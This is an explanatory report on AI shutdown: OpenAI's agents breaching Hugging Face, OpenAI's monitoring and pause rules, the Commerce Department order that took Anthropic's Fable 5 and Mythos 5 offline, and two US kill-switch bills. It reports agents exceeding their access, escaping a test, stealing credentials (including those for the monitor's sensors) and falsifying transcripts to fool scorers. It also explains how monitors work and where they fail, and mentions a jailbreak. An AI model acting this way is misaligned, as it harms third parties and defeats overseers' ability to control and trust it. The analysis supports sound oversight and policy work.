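The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the breach, and the staff who investigated it traced the activity to the right test. They also saw that agents were passing messages through an internal server and using it as a route through the network. Detection had therefore worked, and the failure was in deciding how to respond. Axios concludes in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of them should have led to an earlier response.

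On 5 July, OpenAI stopped the server but did not end the tests. Staff closed the security hole they knew about, rebuilt the server and restarted the tests. By 8 July, agents were back on the internet. The people who approved the restart did not yet know what was wrong with the agents themselves.

Hugging Face found the intrusion largely by using a language model to sort through security alerts for signs of a real attack. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agents' last action came at 14.14 UTC on 13 July, after the company's security team had cut network access. That was nearly two and a half days after the agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers. The attack had spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day.

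But Hugging Face could only defend its own systems. It did not know which model was behind the attack, so it could not contact the developer. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data.

Many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, but Wijk and colleagues could not say why so many ended at once. OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were involved, so it can't have ended them because of the attack.

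On 19 July, different agents were breaking into OpenAI's own research systems. The first stops came five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, including credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. OpenAI doesn't report that they interfered with the tool, but an alarm is of little use if the system it monitors can get its credentials. As at Knight Capital, staff looked for the cause while the system kept running.

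The next day OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already revoked them, which was how OpenAI learned that it was responsible. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

Making sure that everything had stopped took longer still. Responders deleted 22 administrator accounts the models had created. They also had to deal with keys and code left behind by earlier agents, which agents running on another model had used on 19 July to regain administrator access. By 23 July, staff had reported that every job using the research model's family was shut down. On 25 July, OpenAI halted all training and inference for the model most responsible for the attack. Four days later, it found another version from the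 same family and shut that down too.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's new procedure assigns the detection to a machine and gives people a deadline for the decision. It works as follows:

1. An AI monitor reads each agent's chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out as it works, together with the agent's actions. It looks for signs of deception, data theft, sabotage or attempts to get round safeguards.
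2. If the monitor flags something, an automated system notifies security and research staff. OpenAI's goal is to do this within 30 minutes.
3. The most severe alerts, such as one for crossing a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. The staff can end the experiment immediately.
4. If they cannot establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

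If the goal for notifications also applies to pages, agents could run for an hour after the monitor flags them without anyone missing a deadline. Stopping them within an hour would still have been fast enough on 19 July, when the agents read the 956 secrets two hours and 40 minutes after the alert. OpenAI now requires this monitoring when models use tools in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or in evaluations, if they are at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the breach. For its more advanced Astra-class models, the requirement covers all tool use.

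The procedure is partly autonomous and partly human-operated. A machine raises the alarm, and under a rule written in advance, the test must stop unless staff can prove that the alarm is false. On 27 June, staff had needed a reason to stop the test. The new rule would let them stop it before they understood what the agents were doing, guidance that Knight's engineers lacked.

This rule is weaker than the vigilance alarm on a train because somebody at OpenAI still has to carry out the pause. If nobody responds to the page, the agents keep running. OpenAI says it is working on infrastructure to end evaluations when paged staff do not respond within a short time. That would make stopping the default in practice as well as in the written rule.

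Even then, much would depend on what staff accept as a false alarm. The responders in June knew that the agents were taking a hacking test, so they may have thought the probing was a normal part of it. But the alert was accurate, and the new rule, read strictly, would have required a pause if OpenAI had graded the alert as severe. People who receive many false alarms tend to dismiss real ones, and OpenAI's report gives no false-alarm rate for the monitor. The rule is also company policy, so OpenAI can relax it if the pauses become a nuisance.

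Staff also need a way to pause enough agents at once. Stopping one agent in July would have achieved little, since hundreds were sharing what they found and new batches joined on 10 and 11 July. OpenAI is therefore building tools to halt jobs across the company by type of agent, task or workload. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells a similar tool. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, an operator can halt anything from a single request to a whole company account, and the tool then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft claims the halt works even if the agent tries to evade it.

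### Would the monitor have caught the attack?

OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have paged the security team "more than a day before" the models breached Hugging Face. The company was already monitoring much of its training and internal coding work in this way, but not these tests. During the investigation, it improved the monitor's ability to recognise the behaviour seen in the attack, so the monitor may be better at catching a repeat of the July incident than a new kind. Wijk and colleagues did not check the estimate, because OpenAI's planned fixes were outside the scope of their review and they did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

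The estimate is plausible because many of the agents described their actions openly. One wrote of the attack on Hugging Face, "This is arguably unauthorized," and continued. A monitor that can read such a sentence doesn't need to infer much from network traffic. But a page is only a warning, and staff had already received one on 27 June. An extra day would have helped only if staff had used it to stop the tests.

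Monitors can use an agent's reasoning to trigger a shutdown only while the record of it is legible and accurate. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had researched ways to falsify their own transcripts, mainly to fool the test's automatic scorer, and had worked out how to make it look as if they had run a different command. About 7 per cent of the transcripts the researchers evaluated contained successful falsification, all of it on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs its monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the monitors use a different record from the one the researchers read.

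Future models may also be harder to read. On 9 September, US senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was troubled by reports that changes at OpenAI had made its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, "even less auditable and more prone to deception". If those reports, which he had not tested himself, are right, the monitor will be least reliable on the models that most need monitoring.

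### The plan to remove the person

OpenAI says its end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", as part of a tiered system in which the response depends on the severity of the alert. Presumably staff would still review lesser alerts, while the most severe would stop the agents before anyone could object. This goes further than ending a test when nobody answers a page, because in that case a person who answers can still clear the alarm.

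OpenAI already lets one model block another's actions on a much smaller scale. Its coding product, Codex, has an "auto-review" mode in which a second model checks any action that needs special permission, and either blocks a risky one or asks the user. The mode was not on during the July tests. In preliminary experiments afterwards, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run the company examined. Wrongly shutting down a model that many people are using would be much more disruptive than wrongly blocking one action.

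An autonomous shutdown would need a precise trigger. OpenAI is drawing up severity levels for behaviour such as trying to cross a security boundary or coordinating with other agents without permission. This can be difficult in a test like ExploitGym, where agents are supposed to hack their assigned target and a monitor has to distinguish that from hacking anything else. OpenAI is also adding tripwires based on deception, which usually means decoys that an agent has no legitimate reason to touch. Decoys are a clearer trigger because nobody has to judge what the agent intended.

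The usual argument for taking people out of the shutdown decision is that they are too slow, and the July attack only partly supports it. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to controlling systems across several of its clusters. That is fast for a company whose staff are away for the weekend, but pausing the agents within 30 minutes of a good alarm would have been soon enough. People at OpenAI failed mainly by dismissing an accurate alert and not passing on what they knew. An autonomous switch would have prevented the first mistake if its designers had set it to trip on that kind of activity.

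Members of Congress pressed OpenAI for details, and bills on who may order a shutdown followed. On 10 August, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led 28 members in demanding more information, including the relevant logs, according to his office's *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident* (2026). OpenAI replied to Casar and Doris Matsui, also a Democrat, on 2 September. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* reports that the company was developing "automated shutdown" capabilities and would monitor more closely which tools its systems use and what steps they take.

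The letter seems to have added little to what OpenAI had published a week earlier. The Next Web (2026) noted that it did not include the logs and that autonomous shutdown was still a goal rather than a working system. In a follow-up letter, Casar wrote that OpenAI had pointed him to its conference talk, its blog post and existing public reports. He asked for fuller answers by 15 September.

### Anthropic's emphasis on detection

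Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also uses AI to monitor AI. Axios reports that the company has concentrated more on testing whether monitors can spot sabotage than on shutting systems down automatically. When the monitoring system detects suspicious behaviour, it can flag it, delay a risky action and alert a person. Anthropic also let METR, an outside organisation, attack the system for three weeks. METR found several previously unknown weaknesses, and Anthropic has since fixed some of them. In Anthropic's own tests, monitors missed some misbehaviour.

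There is a good case for testing detection first, as rocket engineers did on their "ride along" flights. A shutdown triggered by a poor monitor will fail to stop real attacks and will interrupt harmless work, however quickly it acts. It is also sensible to let a monitor that nobody fully trusts yet pause a single action, because a person can release the action if the monitor was wrong.

On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had an accurate alert, but no rule required them to act on it, so better detection would not have helped. Anthropic could have the same problem if the people its monitors alert are free to let the agent continue.

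Outsiders could judge Anthropic's monitoring more easily if they knew how often its models had misbehaved. Casar asked how many times in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its authorised container, the restricted environment meant to confine it. Casar's office says Anthropic's reply did not address the question.

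## The June 2026 order that took Anthropic's models offline

On 12 June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop giving foreigners access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that evening, and the public could not use Fable 5 again until 1 July. No government is known to have come closer to switching off a frontier model. A briefing from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

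Anthropic had released the models only three days earlier. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, which the company considered better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was open to the public, with safeguards meant to block dangerous hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted organisations to use in defending computer systems.

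### What the Commerce Department ordered

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), News Times' reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter's main demand. Until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to either model, wherever that person was. This requirement also covered the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply.

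He cited two legal powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

Lutnick did not explain the risk. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that its understanding was that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, gave a similar account but considered the jailbreak far more dangerous than Anthropic did.

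### Why everyone lost access

The order still allowed Americans to use the models, but Anthropic says it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States. Many requests came from other companies' software, which might be acting for staff of several nationalities.

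The order took effect immediately. Anthropic received it at 5.21 p.m. Eastern time, and a member of the House of Lords said the company had less than 90 minutes to comply, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Anthropic faced possible prosecution if it gave access to anyone the order barred, so it blocked all users from the affected models. Its other models stayed available.

### Detection, decision, stop and confirmation

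Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found the problem through testing. They prompted Fable 5 in a way that got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's first statement did not mention that code. Anthropic said it knew of no jailbreak that had led to a harmful result.

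The Commerce Department made the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export-control bureau, told Congress in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the government based the decision on its own assessment of how dangerous it would be to let the model spread. The officials had no limit set in advance to compare their evidence with, as a rocket's safety computer does. As Anthropic points out, governments and companies had no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak was.

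Anthropic carried out the stop. It also asked Amazon's cloud business, which offered the models to its own customers, to revoke access for "all users in all regions", LBC reports. This ended outside use but left the weights intact, and the order did not bar Anthropic's American staff from running the models. A similar order would have done little to stop the July attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running those agents itself.

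Confirming compliance was the weakest step. Anthropic announced that it had disabled the models, and a US official confirmed that the order existed. Customers could see that the models had stopped responding, but not whether Anthropic's foreign employees had also stopped using them.

### How access returned

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place, presumably because anyone could sign up for it, even though it had stronger safeguards than Mythos 5.

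The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Lutnick confirmed the change. Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5, including for partners abroad.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the model. The company says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and prompt reports of serious jailbreaks. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* says Anthropic made these security commitments before Commerce dropped the requirement. The classifier filters one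 kind of request, whereas the order had taken the whole model offline.

### Effects on customers and other countries

Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Business customers had to find and redirect every program that called the models, including programs set to adopt Anthropic's latest model automatically. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, a US company, said Fable 5 had been "integral to building and operating its platform". Customers could switch to an older Claude model, but Greenberg Traurig warned that they might have to check it against their own rules and contracts first.

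*The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access. Nolan names no hospital whose work suffered, and few hospitals can have come to rely on a model that had been public for three days. The larger concern was that they could also lose access to a model they did rely on.

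The British government asked for an exemption and was reportedly told there was "zero chance" (The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*). An exemption might not have helped much, since Anthropic would still have had to distinguish British users from other foreigners.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had examined both models before their release. In the opinion article *Britain needs domestic AI power now or risks becoming a US vassal*, Holly (2026) complained that the order now locked the institute out. The lockout worked against even the order's own aims, because the institute's researchers were among the people most likely to find the next jailbreak.

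In the House of Lords on 16 June, one member asked whether growing dependence on US companies in health, education and security was a critical vulnerability. Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, predicted that the United States would restrict access again and called for a British model. The minister replied that the government was investing £1.6 billion in British AI. She said sovereignty was less about controlling models than about making technologies that other countries cannot do without. Such technologies might give Britain something to bargain with in the next dispute, but they would not keep a hospital's software running until it was settled.

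Other governments drew similar lessons. The European Union negotiated for weeks to get an offer of Mythos access, then lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned against relying too heavily on certain models, saying "It is never a good idea to have one option" (Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026)). The full shutdown applied to Americans and foreigners alike, but when access partly returned on 26 June, only American organisations were approved and partners abroad had to wait.

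### Was the order justified?

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the government's case as Sacks put it. Sacks said a partner trusted by both sides had shown that Fable 5's safeguards could fail, enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, but the company refused, putting a consumer product ahead of safety, and the government reluctantly imposed the export control as a last resort. InfoQ (2026) quotes Sacks as saying the administration wanted the flaw fixed and the model back on sale as soon as possible. One member of the House of Lords also defended the order, saying that US officials had acted urgently with the legislation they had and that American companies had lost access too.

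Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed minor flaws that other public models could find. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company accepted that government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter urging Lutnick to lift the controls, according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

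Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and reported that all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. If that is right, Amazon's findings were weak grounds for withdrawing Fable 5 worldwide. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. A better argument for the order was the risk that someone would find a more powerful jailbreak. Holly reports that the British institute had made "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak", one that would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities, and Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find one.

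Some critics suspected that the order was motivated by a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, and the two were still in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and Rozenshtein noted reports that the government did not plan to control comparable models from other companies. Two weeks later, however, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to trusted partners at the government's request. The government was therefore worried about more than one company, although its request to OpenAI was not an order like the one Anthropic received.

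### Is answering a prompt an export?

Under export law's "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as sending it to that person's country. The U.S. Code also allows interim controls "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export", as Lutnick's letter did. Before Bloomberg published the letter, Rozenshtein wrote that the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. He suggested that some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyberweapon.

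The letter, however, restricted the models themselves. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that Anthropic does not release the technology to people who use a model over the internet, because they never receive its weights or source code. Commerce might reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training its own model on the answers (distillation). The essay responds that engineers can also laboriously reconstruct source code from an ordinary finished program, yet the deemed-export rule still excludes finished programs.

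The Commerce Department's past advice also weakens its position. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, it issued opinions that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and Mayer Brown says the opinions were still on its website. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought the department lacked that power. The military-intelligence rule is also a poor fit for an order that covers every foreigner, including people with no link to military intelligence.

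### What Anthropic and its customers could do

Anthropic could apply for a licence through the Commerce Department's website or persuade the department to change its mind. It evidently persuaded the department, since Lutnick dropped the licence requirement altogether.

Going to court would have been harder. The U.S. Code exempts export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which people usually challenge federal agencies. According to ACUS, a federal agency that studies administrative procedure, a similar exemption in an earlier export statute made licensing decisions "final and unreviewable". A court may still hear a claim that officials exceeded the powers Congress gave them.

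Legion LegalTech made that claim when it sued on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the court with nothing to decide. A company that loses a model for 18 days needs a ruling sooner than an ordinary lawsuit can deliver.

### An improvised switch

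Lutnick's letter took the models offline within hours because Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled all the computers that ran them. Such an order could not have recalled a model whose weights were already public.

Export controls sort people by nationality, which works when a company ships goods to a known buyer. That sorting failed for a service with millions of users, and the order stopped far more than intended. Rozenshtein pointed out that controls on foreign employees could also exclude researchers needed to fix the flaw. Ordering Anthropic to block the reported technique, or to suspend Fable 5's coding features until it had, would have matched the stated danger more closely.

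Members of Congress from both parties questioned the approach. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected to making policy through private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies more closely before funding more enforcement. Lawmakers have since proposed a dedicated power in the AI Kill Switch Act, though DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) traces that bill to the OpenAI breach.

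Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting companies to submit advanced models for government testing before release. The scheme was voluntary, and the White House had explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. But Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not take part. A company deciding whether to volunteer must now consider that it could lose the right to serve its customers if it refuses.

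## Two bills in the US Congress on who may order a shutdown

In June 2026, the Commerce Department took Anthropic's models offline with export controls, which Congress had not designed for switching off an AI system. Members of Congress have since proposed two bills for that purpose. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the largest AI companies to keep a working kill switch and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. The AI Emergency Button Act would also require a switch but would let the company decide whether to use it. Congress had passed neither bill by late November.

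The AI Kill Switch Act has a sponsor from each party, the California Democrat Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran. They introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* called the breach the trigger for the bill. But the copy of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on Lieu's website has a drafting date of 13 July, a week before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. The breach gave the sponsors a vivid example, but they seem to have written the bill without it in mind, which may be why the bill is a poor fit for the breach.

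### Which companies and models the bill covers

The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It covers a company if the company runs such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates' revenue. Anyone who runs or supplies the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt.

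The company test depends on who runs the model, not who trained it. A cloud company that resells another developer's model could be covered if it earned enough. A developer that only publishes its weights for others to run would probably not be covered, although these models are the hardest to switch off. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu quotes him as saying that "advanced closed-weight models", whose weights the developer keeps to itself, are already hacking other companies.

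The test uses the previous year's revenue, and a new model has none. A company might therefore argue that the law does not apply to its latest model until the following year, even if the company earns billions from older models. The answer depends on whether the bill's phrase "such technology" means a single system or all of the company's systems above the $100 million line. The Secretary of Homeland Security could settle the question, because the bill requires the department to update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The department would act through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

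### What companies would have to be able to do

A covered company would have to be able to do four things:

- stop inference
- end user access
- suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut down the technology

The bill does not define the last of these. It presumably means more than stopping inference, but the text does not mention halting training or revoking credentials that an agent has collected elsewhere, both of which OpenAI had to do in July.

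The sponsors also want milder options, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. Rep. Ted Lieu's office calls this a "graduated response framework" that the act would establish (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Under the bill's text, however, the Secretary only has to consider requiring such a framework. The Secretary also has to consider the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, but the bill does not require companies to keep a fallback ready. Anthropic's business customers could at least switch to an older Claude model in June, and a hospital that relied on a newer model would need the same option.

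The bill also sets no reliability standard, so an AI company would not have to show that its switch works. US rocket regulations set a reliability standard for termination systems, and stock exchanges rehearse market-wide halts. CISA would publish voluntary standards for shutdowns within 180 days, but these would come three months after the binding rules.

Another clause excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company fixes the defect within 30 days of discovering it. That is reasonable for a fault found in a routine check. Read literally, the clause would also excuse a company whose switch failed on the day the Secretary ordered a shutdown, if the company repaired it within 30 days.

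### What counts as an incident

The Secretary could order a shutdown only after a "covered incident", and the bill lists four kinds:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
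- The developer or operator loses control, meaning that the system pursues a goal they did not intend. Examples include disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure, changing safety restrictions without permission, and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

None of these counts if it happens during red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, or during "other structured testing".

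Only the second kind of incident requires any harm, so the government could act before anyone got hurt, for example if a model hid a single action from a monitor. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* describes this power too narrowly, as one to act when a deployed model "causes catastrophic harm".

The disadvantage is that minor misbehaviour could also qualify. A coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug is arguably pursuing a goal that nobody intended. The bill deals with this by requiring any order to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The Secretary also could not add to the list, because the power to update definitions covers only those of the company and the technology.

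The government would often have to rely on companies to report incidents, and companies would have 15 days to do so after becoming aware of one. The attack on Hugging Face lasted less than three days. Reports made on a 15-day deadline would help investigators but would usually arrive too late for an emergency stop.

### The order and how a company could challenge it

Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies. Neither could veto it. The company would have to carry out the order, preserve the model's weights and records of its activity, and notify users as far as practicable. Keeping the weights would let investigators find out what went wrong.

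The bill's confirmation provisions are stronger than any the government had in June. The company would have to tell the Secretary that it had complied, and the department would then have to verify this through an audit, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. The Secretary would also have to report to Congress, naming the company and explaining the incident, the finding behind the order and each action ordered. The bill sets no deadline for that report.

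A company would have 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider an order, which would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the petition would fail automatically. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The order would have no expiry date, and the court would have no deadline to rule.

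| | The June order to Anthropic | An order under the AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Commerce Secretary, without review by other departments | The Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence |
| Grounds | A national security risk that the letter did not explain | A finding that a covered incident has occurred |
| What it can demand | A licence before any foreigner gets access | Any of the four required stops, in proportion to the incident |
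| Who confirms the stop | The company | The company, followed by a government audit |
| How the company can object | Apply for a licence, with little prospect of court review | Petition within 48 hours and go to court within 60 days |

The bill gives these rights only to the company that receives the order. A customer such as Legion LegalTech, which sued over the loss of Fable 5, would be entitled to notice where practicable, but would have no right under the bill to petition or seek review.

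A company that broke the general rules would face a penalty of up to $2 million a day. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, nearly 15 times the average daily revenue of a company that only just met the $500 million test. The department would have to offer a hearing before imposing either penalty, so neither would force a stop within hours. The Secretary could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a federal court to intervene.

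### Would the bill have covered the Hugging Face breach?

Lieu's office says the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents", meaning the breach and the June dispute over Anthropic's models. There is good reason to doubt that it addresses the breach, because its text excludes structured testing. OpenAI said, in a statement quoted in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), that the incident "occurred during an internal evaluation", which sounds very much like structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) still listed the question as open in late November.

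The government could argue that the agents were no longer in a test once they were breaking into another company's servers. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had escaped from theirs. But the bill also excludes "other structured testing", which it doesn't define or limit to controlled environments. OpenAI could respond that the attack was part of the agents' attempt to pass the test, since they were apparently looking for clues to how OpenAI scored it.

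Excluding tests makes sense because companies would have less reason to run them if a model that hid something during a test could trigger a shutdown order. Congress could keep that protection and still cover an event like the July breach by excluding only incidents that stay inside the test environment.

A second obstacle is that OpenAI had not released one of the models involved. The bill covers companies based on the technology they offer to others and earn money from, so a company could argue that the law doesn't apply to a model used only by its own staff. DW also noted that the proposed mechanism would not stop a product still in testing. This gap is serious because a developer's staff may work with its most capable model long before anyone else does.

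Even without these gaps, the Secretary could not have ordered OpenAI to stop the attack in time, because OpenAI only learned that its agents were involved a week after the attack ended. An order might have sped up the clean-up, and government auditors might have found the related model that OpenAI overlooked until 29 July.

### Would it have reached Anthropic's models?

The emergency power would probably not have applied to Anthropic in June either. The Secretary must determine that a covered incident "has occurred", but officials were acting on the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had found in testing. Anthropic knew of no harm from the jailbreak, and no one reported that the model had resisted a shutdown or hidden anything.

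The bill's closest match to a jailbreak is its example of a system that changes its own safety restrictions without permission, but in a jailbreak a person gets around them. The bill is mainly about models that misbehave, while the Commerce Department was worried about people misusing a model.

Other parts of the bill can apply before an incident occurs. Companies must be able to suspend any pattern of use that the Secretary identifies as posing a risk, and the milder measures apply when there is "evidence of a credible risk". These provisions cover what companies must be able to do, but the Secretary's power to give orders comes from a separate subsection, which requires an incident.

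The bill's supporters describe this power in conflicting ways. In the sponsors' press release, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation says the government could act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI says it could order a shutdown "when a serious incident occurs", which is closer to the bill's text.

The bill would not prevent a repeat of the June order, because it amends the Homeland Security Act and does not change export-control law. A company could comply with every duty in the bill and still receive another letter from the Commerce Department.

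A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would cover some of what the AI Kill Switch Act leaves out. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July. The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The Secretary could therefore act on unreleased models, and before any incident. The definitions in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026) also mention cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control.

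But the risk would have to be both imminent and catastrophic, and probably neither event met that standard. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Secretary act on less serious misbehaviour, but only after it had happened. Congress could combine the two approaches by letting officials order a narrow restriction when there is evidence of a serious risk, but a full shutdown only after an incident.

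### Kennedy's emergency button

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, took up the idea in the Senate in September with his AI Emergency Button Act. According to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026), the bill would have required AI developers to build in a way for humans to shut their systems down. Kennedy said it would apply to any company that wants "to sell an advanced AI model" in the United States, and that the companies, not the federal government, would be responsible for triggering the switch.

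On 16 September, he asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which skips the usual debate and vote but fails if a single senator objects. He warned that AI systems able to improve themselves could, at worst, escape human control. He admitted the bill was imperfect. The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’* quotes him as saying lawmakers would otherwise never get off their "ice cold, lazy butts".

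Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. A News reports that he wanted Congress to understand the technology better before imposing a broad requirement that could affect search engines and medical software. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Kennedy refused, saying another study could delay action further.

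The next day, Paul told reporters that regulating a whole industry in a single day on the Senate floor would be "crazy", according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). His objection to the procedure is reasonable, since Kennedy was asking senators to skip the stage at which they would normally hear from the industry and amend the text. His medical example is a weaker objection to the AI Kill Switch Act, because few makers of prescription software earn $500 million a year from a frontier model, so most would not have to build anything. They could still lose the model their software runs on if the Secretary ordered the model's developer to shut it down.

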